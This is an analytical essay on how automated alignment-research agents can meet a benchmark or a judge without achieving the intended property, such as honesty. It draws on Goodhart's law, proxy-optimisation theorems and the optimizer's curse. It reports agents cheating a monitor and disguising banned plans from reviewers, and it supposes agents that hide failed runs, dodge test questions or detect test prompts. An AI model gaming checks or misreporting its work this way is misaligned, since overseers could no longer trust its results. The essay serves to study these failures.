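# How Automated Researchers Can Satisfy a Vague Alignment Target Without Meeting Its Intent

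## The argument, and four ways a target can fail

Automated alignment research uses AI agents to study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents are language models that work for hours or days with little human direction. They read papers, propose ideas, write code, train other models and report their findings. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which it describes as a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, according to Jackson Chen's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

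Anyone who gives such an agent a task has to put what they want into words and then test whether the agent has delivered it. Both the words and the test are usually narrower than what the person wants, so an agent can satisfy them without meeting the person's actual goal. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in 1975, when he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. People now use the name *Goodhart's law* for many kinds of failure in which a measure stops tracking what it stood for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, argues that optimisation turns a small gap between the stated goal and the real one into a large one.

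In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Anthropic's model Claude and set them to work on ten faults in small language models, one fault at a time. Four agents first compile a survey of earlier methods. Five others then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up the top one as a short paper without results. A monitoring model reads the code and approves or rejects it. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes, hands it to a separate evaluator, posts the score and starts again, for up to 48 hours. People still choose the purpose of the work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents that build benchmarks, found that human input mattered most in forming ideas.

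### From a wish to a check

The *intended property* is what the people who set the task want to be true of the model. The *stated target* is the wording they use to give the task. The *check* is whatever decides whether a piece of research counts as a success, such as a benchmark, an AI judge, a human reviewer or a program that verifies proofs.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, one of the ten intended properties was, roughly, that the model does not deceive. The stated target was narrower, requiring only that the model stop stating things it knows to be false when someone pressures it. The check was narrower still, a combined score on three parts of MASK, a public benchmark. The researchers narrowed the scope deliberately. For instance, they treat lying on instruction as a different mechanism that may need a different fix.

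Some narrowing is unavoidable. As *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers therefore use *proxies*, measurable quantities such as scores on honesty tests, and have to judge how much they can infer about the model from a good score. Anthropic's summary of the Claude study, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), similarly acknowledges that success in alignment research is very hard to measure, whereas benchmarks can quantify common failures.

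### What "remove deception" can mean

Suppose an agent is told to "remove deception" from a model. This instruction has at least four readings, and for each one the agent could deliver a training method that satisfies that reading but fails another. The methods below are hypothetical. In each example, a car dealer uses the trained model to answer buyers' questions about a car with a cracked engine block.

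On the *truth reading*, the model should make no false statements. The automated researcher delivers a method that makes the model check each sentence before writing it. When the buyer asks about the car, the model lists the new tyres and the full service history but leaves out the engine. Every sentence is true, but the buyer is still deceived. Omission is a standard way to deceive without lying, a distinction that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains.

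The *belief reading* forbids statements that contradict the model's own belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the receiver take it to be true. An automated researcher can satisfy this reading by changing what the model believes. It trains the model on documents that describe the engine as sound, and the model comes to believe them. The model then sincerely repeats the false claim, which fails the truth reading. The change may also be hard to detect from outside, because it can be unclear whether a context makes a model lie or alters what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found this problem in existing tests.

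Other definitions start from the listener. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure of this kind, "belief misalignment", which matched human judgements of deception better than four earlier metrics. On this *listener reading*, the order is to leave nobody with a false belief. An automated researcher can meet it by adding a second model that appends a correction to each reply, so that the buyer learns about the engine. But the first model still lies, which fails the belief reading, and anyone who later runs it without the second model gets the lies uncorrected.

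On the *score reading*, the agent's goal is a perfect score on the MASK benchmark. MASK puts a model under pressure to misstate a fact, asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and compares the answers. A reply counts as a lie only if it contradicts a belief that the model holds consistently. Evasive replies and replies from a model with no stable belief don't count as lies, and Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude omissions. A method that makes the model evasive under pressure could therefore earn a perfect score but fail the listener reading, because the model could still write a sales page that avoids mentioning the engine.

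One of the human researchers who contributed an idea to the study by Chen and colleagues wanted to reject any trained model that hedged more than it did before training, because a model that stops expressing beliefs looks safer but is less honest. The study's sample briefing, written for a different fault, also tells the agents that refusing or hedging cannot raise the score.

Tests for deception tend to leave out intent, even when the definition includes it. A formal definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires that the deceiver intentionally causes the other party's decision, that the other party holds a false belief, and that the deceiver does not share that belief. Ren and colleagues also mention intent in their definition, but their benchmark, MASK, builds it into the scenarios and does not test for it. *ASSERT* (2026), a procedure for auditing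 AI systems, openly drops intent on the grounds that a transcript does not reveal it, and instead scores material misrepresentation, including misleading omissions. The reply about the tyres would count as deception under ASSERT but not under MASK. A definition based on outcomes may be good enough for rating how risky a system is, but according to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), it is too coarse for finding a fix because it does not distinguish a model that happens to mislead from one that picks a statement because it misleads.

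A bad output can get through because of the wording of the target or because of the check, and the remedies differ. The wording is at fault if a judge who applied the stated target literally and never erred would still pass the output; otherwise the check is at fault. If the target is "no statement against the model's own belief", the method that changed the model's beliefs would pass this judge, so the target has to be rewritten and a better benchmark would not help. A method that taught the model to recognise MASK-style prompts and be honest only on those would not pass, so there the check is at fault. With a target as loose as "remove deception", even a perfect judge has to choose an interpretation, and in practice whoever builds the check chooses it. The wording is still at fault in that case because it left the choice open.

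### The argument

1. The stated target, or the check that stands in for it, admits research outputs that miss the intended property.
2. An automated researcher that tries many outputs and keeps the best will find some with high scores.
3. Some of the highest-scoring outputs are among those that miss the intended property.
4. The check, including any review or held-out test that follows the score, does not expose them.
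5. Nothing that happens later corrects the error.

If all five hold, people will accept research that satisfies their words or their test but misses what they meant, and they will build on it. The argument does not depend on an agent plotting against anyone. Bowkis and colleagues, at the British government's AI Security Institute, make a version of it for agents with no covert aim. A blog essay, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a comic video in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in transparent ink. A client who understands this little cannot say what is needed or tell a good expert from a bad one.

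Each premise can be tested. One worked example of an output that meets the target but not its intent is enough to establish premise 1, and the evasive model on MASK comes close to being one. Such an example would not show that these outputs do damage, but a theorem on incomplete targets gives conditions under which they do. Premise 2 is false if the best score does not rise with more attempts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, it rose on all ten faults, so premise 2 appears to hold, at least where a benchmark provides a quick score.

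The third premise is harder to settle, and it depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose that 2% of an agent's proposals work by making the model evasive, and that these outscore every legitimate method. Among 10 proposals, the chance of at least one evasive method is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Among 150, roughly the number of scored methods behind a best result in the Claude study, it is 95%. Both the 2% and the assumption that evasion wins are made up. To test the premise on a real task, researchers need a second measurement that is closer to the intended property and wasn't used for selection. They need to apply it to middling outputs as well as the winners. If the winners do as well on it as their scores predict, premise 3 is false for that task.

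Premise 4 calls for testing the check with planted errors, by giving it some outputs with known flaws and counting how many it passes. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a benchmark, HackBench, on which current research agents could not locate hacks well enough, and Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team hides errors in a body of papers and another looks for them. There are also grounds for optimism. In a reply to the essay on outsourcing, a commenter objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so clients can get some value from work they could not do themselves. The speaker in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is most hopeful about research that experiments and formal methods can evaluate. Both points apply more strongly to a proof or a piece of code than to the question of what a MASK score implies about whether a model is honest.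 That question is a "fuzzy" task, in Bowkis and colleagues' terms, and even experts may err in the same direction on it.

Evidence on premise 5 takes the longest to gather, because someone has to track accepted results to see how many are later overturned, and whether that happens before anyone relies on them. Physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to show that science often corrects its own errors of judgement, but they argue that alignment cannot count on this, because the correction may come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. The essay on outsourcing adds that clients cannot use iteration to fix failures they cannot see. The premise is weaker for today's models than for future ones, since Bowkis and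 colleagues grant that misalignment is now often easy to catch.

### Goodhart's law in four forms

Premise 3 is that high scores and the intended property diverge. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways this happens. It describes a *regulator* who has a true goal G but can act only on a metric M, and who keeps every state of the world in which M reaches some threshold c. In research, the states are research outputs, G is the intended property and M is the score. Raising c increases the *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly someone selects or trains outputs for a high score. Keeping the best of 150 attempts instead of the best of 10 also increases it.

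*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. In the simplest model, where M = G + noise, an output with a very high M probably has both a high G and some good luck, so its G tends to fall short of its M. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The same thing can happen in research. If 100 training methods each leave the model honest on 60% of the questions one might ask, and each is tested on 50 questions, the winner will score around 77%. Reporting that score would mislead, even though nobody did anything wrong. (A close relative is the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate.) Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable with any inexact metric. Its seriousness depends on the gap between measure and goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi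 and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the gap's distribution, roughly how often the gap is very large, determines whether further optimisation is merely useless or does harm.

In *extremal Goodhart*, the link between the score (M) and the goal (G) breaks down at unusually high scores. This can happen because the link was an approximation that was good enough only in the ordinary range. It can also happen because the world changes past a certain point, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as G = M + x up to a level a and G = M + y beyond it. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. In the case of honesty, existing models might score between 30% and 70% on a test, with the better scorers also misleading people less. An automated researcher could then push a model to 99%, with the last gains coming from replies with so little content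 that readers fill the gaps with wrong guesses. More test questions would fix the regressional case but not this one, because all the earlier data came from the ordinary range.

*Causal Goodhart* happens when someone changes the proxy directly and the goal doesn't change, because the proxy never caused it. Suppose honest models happen to write "I am not sure" more often than dishonest ones. An automated researcher notices the correlation, trains a model to add the phrase, and reports a gain in honesty, even though the model lies as much as before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained against a learned score, gives answer length as its example. Long answers may be better on average because they are informative, but selecting for length then yields long answers that are no better.

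*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second agent with its own goal. The agent may have this goal from the start and manipulate the regulator's selection to serve it. For example, an agent that favours one line of research might submit only results that leave its favourite with the highest score. The regulator may also create the problem by offering an incentive, as in the story of the colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, an automated researcher might be rewarded in training for reports that an AI judge accepts. If it learns that the judge is more likely to accept reports that don't mention failed runs, it may stop mentioning them.

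The causal and adversarial forms can look alike from outside. Manheim and Garrabrant give a teacher who alters test scores as an example of causal Goodhart, but note that this holds only if the teacher is the regulator. A teacher who is an agent under someone else's regulation is a different case. Similarly, an automated researcher's failure is causal if it has the same goal as the people who set the task but is mistaken about what causes what. The failure is adversarial if the researcher is pursuing the score or acceptance and exploits the check to get it, even without malice.

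*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* finds the scheme's "adversarial" category too broad to be of much use, and doubts that the original law was about regressional error. Both complaints seem fair as points about definition. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that the forms often occur together, so a single failure may deserve two labels. The labels are useful when they point to different repairs: a larger test for noise, data from the extreme range for a relationship that breaks down there, an experiment on causes for a mistaken causal link, and a check outside the agent's influence for an agent with its own aim.

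### Bad models and misleading research

The argument above concerns what people conclude from research about models, while much of the writing on these effects concerns what a model does, as with the long answers. For example, a model behaves badly if it lies to a car buyer, and research is misleading if it reports that the lying has halved when the model has only learned to dodge the test's questions. Either problem can occur without the other. An accurate report that a method failed misleads no one, even though the model is still bad. A report on a model that really has improved may credit the wrong cause and lead later projects to pursue it.

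Selection pressure affects research well before anybody trains a model. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent ranks a few candidate methods and develops only its top choice, so whatever makes a proposal look promising to the agent shapes what gets tested. Choosing which result to report adds more of this pressure. The best method in the study is the top one of roughly 150, and the researchers say that taking a maximum over noisy evaluations biases its score upwards. They make each agent freeze the description of its method before it sees a result. This prevents the agent from inventing a rationale afterwards, but it doesn't stop the selection among methods.

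The last stage at which errors can enter is acceptance, when people review the work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train agents on human approval, the errors that survive will be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice. Finding no mistakes in these agents' work is therefore weaker evidence that it is correct than finding none in a human colleague's.

### An agent that understands the intent

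An obvious objection is that a capable agent knows what people mean by "remove deception" and is familiar with the philosophical literature on it. The agent could recognise the evasive model as a cheat, discard it and submit something better. Premise 3 would then do no harm in practice, because bad outputs would exist and score well but the agent would not submit them. Even the essay on outsourcing allows for this as the best case, in which an expert ignores the incoherent parts of the order and does what the client needs.

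An agent can understand the intent of a target without acting on it, and a leaderboard ranks methods only by their scores. The record from Chen and colleagues contains evidence for both sides. Their monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 8 of those, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer, which it could hardly have done without understanding the rule. The monitor caught no cheating in the other 98% or so, and none of the confirmed attempts became a reported method. A monitor for cheating would not, however, flag a well-meaning agent that guesses wrong about what its client wanted. Testing the objection requires cases in which the score and the plain intent favour different outputs, to see which output the agent submits and whether it mentions the difference.

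## When maximising an incomplete target does harm

Leaving something out of a target does not always matter. Someone who aims only to walk more steps each day will probably become healthier, even though a step count leaves out diet and sleep. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model of an agent to work out when maximising an incomplete target makes things worse. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts most of the model but disputes the condition under which they expect harm.

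### Why omitted features end at their lower bounds

In the model, a state of the world s is a list of n numbers, one for each feature that people care about. *True utility*, u(s), measures how good the state is and rises with every feature. The proxy depends on fewer than n features and rises with each one it includes. A cost function c(s), which also rises with every feature, represents limited resources, and the agent can only reach states where c(s) ≤ 0. Each feature also has a lower bound. The agent changes the state, by any route, until the proxy is as high as possible.

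Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. Suppose some omitted feature were still above its bound. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free resources, which the agent could spend on a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the agent would not have settled on that state. This argument doesn't require the agent to be hostile towards the omitted features.

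Neth points out that the proof never uses the assumption that true utility rises with every feature, so it also covers a proxy that only correlates with the goal. If people care about x and the agent maximises y, x ends at its lower bound, however closely x and y were correlated beforehand.

This result alone does not establish harm, because an omitted feature may matter so little, relative to the resources it requires, that its best value is its lower bound.

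### An example with two features

Neth works through a case in which people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below 0. Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature uses, so the best state within the limit is a balanced one, with x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

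Suppose the world starts at (3,3), where true utility is 6 and the cost is 8 + 8 = 16. The agent can begin by spending the 4 units left in the budget. That takes x to about 3.58 without touching y, and true utility rises to 6.58. From then on, every gain in x has to come out of y:

| y | Highest affordable x | True utility, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
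| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The last step gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness, and the agent takes it because the proxy still goes up. Maximising x has lowered true utility from 6 to about 4.25.

If the world starts at (2,2) instead, true utility is only 4. The agent can raise x to 4 before the budget runs out, which brings true utility to 6, and then it makes the same bad trades and finishes in the same corner. But 4.25 is slightly better than 4, so people are better off than if the agent had done nothing. The proxy, the limit and the final state are identical in the two cases, and only the starting point differs. (Both accounts assume that the agent uses up spare budget before it cuts y. The model also allows less considerate routes.)

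The blog essay *Constructing Goodhart* argues that most real systems begin with little or no slack, because people have already made the improvements that required no trade-offs. In its example, a factory judged on the number of nails it makes can, once the easy gains are gone, make more nails only by making them smaller. Even then, a factory that has been too perfectionist may benefit at first from a push to make more.

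### Compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for serious harm is that, for every level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good is *compact*. Here, this means that the set includes its edges and does not extend forever in any direction. The condition does not involve lower bounds. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. The happiness and beauty example meets the condition because neither feature can exceed about 4.32, so neither can fall indefinitely while the total stays above a given level.

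Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that compactness holds exactly when incomplete proxies can do unlimited damage. This means that for any incomplete proxy, any feature it omits and any level of true utility, however low, maximising the proxy eventually takes true utility to that level or below if the omitted feature's lower bound is low enough. In the example, if y could fall to −5, the agent would let it fall that far to gain another 0.07 of x, and true utility would end at about −0.68.

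Neth also gives a case where compactness fails and the proxy does no harm. The limit is now x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Maximising y therefore maximises true utility too.

He first objects that compactness is too weak to predict harm. The theorem applies only when the lower bounds are "low enough", and real bounds may not be. The start at (2,2) satisfies compactness but still ends in a gain, because y cannot drop below 0. With a lower bound of −0.3, it would have ended in a small loss.

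He also objects that compactness is too strong, since it rules out every utility function that has a minimum. If utility can't fall below 0, every feasible state has a utility of at least 0, and that set of states isn't compact because it extends downwards without limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, but the agent still goes to the same corner, and true utility still falls, from 0.998 at (3,3) to 0.986. This objection seems decisive for research, where a worthless or misleading paper does limited damage but people would still like to avoid it.

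### Two conditions about balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that at least one omitted feature be above its lower bound in every state that maximises true utility. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy cannot produce the best state, because it pushes all omitted features to their lower bounds. The example satisfies the condition, because the best state has y ≈ 3.32. But missing the best state is a modest failure, and the agent that starts at (2,2) misses it while still improving on its starting state.

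*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start. If so, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start. In the example, the best feasible state with y = 0 is worth 4.25. A start at (3,3), worth 6, therefore satisfies Actual Balance, and a start at (2,2), worth 4, does not. Unlike compactness, the condition correctly separates these two cases.

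Actual Balance is the condition that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the status quo, so assuming it comes close to assuming the conclusion. But people can judge whether it holds in a particular case. Unlike compactness, it only requires them to rank states from better to worse, without a numerical scale of value, which nobody has for honesty or the quality of research.

When numbers are available, Neth defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best achievable true utility minus the true utility that results from maximising the proxy, or 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.4 in the example. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting utility minus that same result, which is 1.75 from (3,3) and −0.25 from (2,2). Measuring beauty properly is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.4 units of utility.

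### Ways to avoid the harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted features constant while the agent works. If the proxy equals true utility with those features fixed, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a researcher proposed a rule against extra hedging, which would do something similar for a single feature. It is difficult to protect many features that nobody has listed.

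They also suggest changing the proxy repeatedly. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true utility gained per unit of cost when that feature rises. When the agent in the example has reached (3.58, 3), budget spent on y yields one and a half times as much utility as budget spent on x, so the proxy should change at that point. They prove that if the proxy always covers the most and the least sensitive features, and everything else stays fixed, the process converges on the best state. The proof assumes compactness and other conditions on the shapes of the utility and cost functions. Neth replies that whoever runs this scheme must be able to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, but people use proxies because they can't measure these things.

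Neth's most practical proposal is "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the agent optimize it, stop when things start to get worse, and then try to build a better one. They only have to know whether true utility is rising or falling. From (3,3), this would stop the agent when true utility is near its peak of 6.58. Neth admits that even the direction can be hard to see, since the damage may appear late or have some other cause. He thinks using several proxies together also helps, but they may all omit the same feature.

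A different remedy, from economics, is to weaken the incentive. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) cites Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 argument that teachers should be paid a fixed salary because pay that depends on test scores would draw their time away from harder-to-measure aims such as creative problem-solving.

### From publication counts to alignment benchmarks

Neth applies the model to an academic department that measures its success by counting publications. At first the count and the research improve together. But the staff have limited time and the count doesn't measure originality or significance, so eventually they flood journals with variations on the same paper. Actual Balance holds if the department's papers had some significance to begin with and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing it.

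An alignment benchmark can omit a feature in the same way. Let x be a model's honesty on the benchmark's questions and y its honesty in ordinary use. An automated researcher has a fixed amount of training time and looks for the training method that gives the highest x. If training on test-like questions leaves less time for training on ordinary conversations, the winning method will spend no time on y. If the original model was fairly honest with its users, a new model that is perfect on the test but misleads them is worse than the original, and Actual Balance holds. If the original model lied to nearly everyone, there was less honesty to lose, and even a lopsided improvement may be worth having.

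This is closest to extremal Goodhart, one of the four forms of Goodhart's law, because the score tracks the goal until the budget runs out. If the agent was told to "make the model honest", the problem is that the check tests only part of honesty. If it was told to raise the benchmark score, the problem is the wording of the task.

### Where research may not fit the model

The theorem assumes a trade-off between every pair of features, which may not hold in research. The easiest way to make a model honest on a varied test may be to make it more honest in general, because teaching it to tell test questions from real ones takes extra work. In that case, lowering y frees no resources, and the proof fails at that step. In Chen and colleagues' results, the agents' best methods also improved behaviour on a held-out benchmark and in open-ended audits, which gives some support to this possibility.

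Neglect is also milder than what happens in the model, where the agent reduces y to increase x. An automated researcher that ignores honesty outside tests may leave it roughly unchanged. It would fall only if dishonesty in ordinary use somehow made the test easier to pass, or if training on the test reduced it as a side effect.

The model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) captures neglect better. Its agent divides a fixed budget of effort between measured and unmeasured kinds of quality, and cares partly about the score and partly about what its principal wants. Wang and Huang prove that the agent always puts too little effort into at least some of the unmeasured kinds, though it may still put some effort into them. Suppose there are two equally important kinds of quality, one measured and one not, each growing with the square root of effort,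 and the agent gives equal weight to the score and to what its principal wants. It will then spend 20% of its effort on the unmeasured kind, where the ideal is 50%. So an agent that partly shares its principal's intent does less harm than the first theorem suggests, but it still skews the work. Wang and Huang add that the shortfall shrinks when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, and that their result does not apply where the evaluation covers everything that matters, as formal verification sometimes can.

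The assumption that the search reaches the maximum is also doubtful. Neth stresses that his results concern the long run and don't show how quickly harm arrives. An agent that stops after 150 methods may stop while x and true utility are still rising together. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a flawed objective does catastrophic harm unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But they also prove that if a penalty keeps the agent close to safe default behaviour, a suitable proxy can leave people better off than they started, even if it contains very little of that information.

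True utility can rise and then fall, as in the table, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews work in which the true reward can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A score that overrates every output by the same amount does no harm, since it still ranks the outputs correctly.

Adding the missing feature to the benchmark fixes the problem only if the features' weights are roughly right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every feature but trade them off differently from the way people do. In its example, a restaurant's AI agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. The same thing can happen in Neth's example. An agent maximising the proxy 20x + y ends in the same corner as before,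 with a true utility of 4.25, while one maximising 2x + y ends at about (3.74, 2.74), with a true utility of 6.47, close to the best possible. Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful weightings exist, and they leave open how likely training is to produce one.

In all these examples the agent also reads its proxy without error, so regressional Goodhart plays no part in them.

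## Why the top-scoring research proposal is usually overrated

A judge can overrate the top research proposal even if it looks for the right thing and its scores are right on average. Each score is partly luck, and the proposal with the highest score was probably luckier than most. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options, such as ways to develop an oil field, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. An automated researcher does much the same when it writes a hundred proposals, has a model score them and develops the top scorer.

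### How picking the highest score creates a bias

Suppose proposal i has true quality qᵢ and score vᵢ. The scores are unbiased, which means that if the judge scored one proposal many times, the average would equal its quality. Let k be the proposal with the highest score and m the one that is truly best. Then

vₖ − qₖ ≥ vₘ − qₖ ≥ vₘ − qₘ

The first step holds because k has the highest score, and the second because m has the highest quality. The choice of m doesn't depend on the scores, so vₘ − qₘ is zero on average. The winner's overstatement, vₖ − qₖ, is therefore at least zero on average, and above zero if there is any chance that the judge picks the wrong proposal.

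Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives this proof and reproduces some of Smith and Winkler's figures. If three proposals are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1, the highest score overstates the winner's quality by 0.85 on average. With four proposals the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. The overstatement shrinks when the proposals differ a lot, because the best one then usually wins. For three proposals spaced one standard deviation apart, the judge picks the best 73% of the time and the average overstatement is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation.)

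### Ten, a hundred and a thousand proposals

Now suppose the proposals differ in quality, and that true quality and noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a proposal picked at random is worth 0 on average. The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, and their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the top score averages 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2. Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each accounts for half of the top score on average.

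| Number of proposals | Top score | True quality of the top scorer | True quality of the best proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Writing more proposals still helps. The winner of 1,000 is worth twice as much as the winner of 10, but the overstatement also doubles, from 1.1 to 2.3. A blog post on statistics, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse lies in expecting too much of the chosen option and doesn't mean the choice was bad. Here the top scorer is the right one to develop, as long as nobody expects it to deliver its score of 4.6. As the last column shows, a judge without noise would pick a proposal worth 1.5 from ten, nearly as much as the noisy judge's pick from a hundred.

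Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, also overstated its gain on a question-classification task, reporting 38.8 points with 16 questions when the real gain was 19.2.

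### Vague proposals

If a proposal to "train the model to value honesty" specifies no data, method or test, the judge has to imagine the project. The judge may imagine something much better or much worse than what the agent will do, so the proposal's score is noisier than a detailed plan's.

Suppose an agent writes 50 precise proposals and 50 vague ones. True quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 for precise proposals and 2 for vague ones. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12 for precise proposals and √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24 for vague ones. The highest of 50 standard normal draws averages 2.25, so the top precise proposal scores about 2.5 and the top vague one about 5.0. But quality accounts for 80% of the variance in the precise scores (1/1.25) and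 only 20% in the vague ones (1/5), so the top precise proposal has an expected quality of about 2.0 and the top vague one about 1.0. An agent that ranks all 100 by raw score will usually develop a vague proposal with about half the expected quality of the top-scoring precise one.

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated the same ratios for a charity evaluator with 15 "grounded" and 15 "speculative" programmes. The programme with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

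When some estimates are noisier than others, picking the highest can even be worse than picking at random. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an example with five actions that are each worth $10 and five that each lose $20. The estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. The highest estimate is for a bad action about nine times out of ten, so picking it loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for picking at random.

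These examples assume that the uncertain options vary no more in true quality than the others do. If vague proposals include more brilliant ideas as well as more terrible ones, their high scores are more trustworthy. As titotal points out, how far to trust a high score depends on the ratio between the spread of the errors and the spread of true quality.

### Shrinking each score by its reliability

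Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. Let m be the average quality of proposals of this kind, s the standard deviation of their quality, and e the standard deviation of the noise. Then

corrected score = m + r(v − m), where r = s²/(s² + e²)

Here r is the *reliability* of the score. The formula comes from predicting quality from the score with a straight line. Since the score is quality plus independent noise, the covariance of quality and score is s² and the variance of the score is s² + e². The best line therefore has slope s²/(s² + e²), which is r, and passes through the point where both score and quality are average. If quality and noise are normally distributed, no curve predicts better than this line.

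In the example, the correction multiplies precise scores by 0.8 and vague ones by 0.2. The top precise proposal goes from 2.5 to 2.0 and the top vague one from 5.0 to 1.0, which reverses their order. A vague proposal needs a raw score four times as high as a precise one's to rank equally. If all proposals were equally noisy, the correction would keep the order the same and change only how good people should expect the winner to be.

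Corrected scores are free of the curse because each one is already the proposal's average true quality given all the scores, whichever proposal ranks first. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof of this and also shows that choosing by corrected scores gives a winner at least as good on average as choosing by raw scores. Both proofs assume that the values of m, s and e are right.

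The average, m, matters most when the typical proposal does harm. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of new versions after the first rewrite improved on the current one. Suppose m is -1, so the average change makes things worse, and s and e are both 1. The corrected gain is then positive only if the measured gain exceeds 1, so a rule that accepts any positive measured gain will accept many harmful changes.

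The reliability that matters is reliability among competing proposals, which is easy to overestimate. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all replies, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good replies. Picking the reply GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. In the simple model above, reliability is the square of the correlation between score and quality, so using the overall correlation would give a reliability of 0.22 instead of 0.07.

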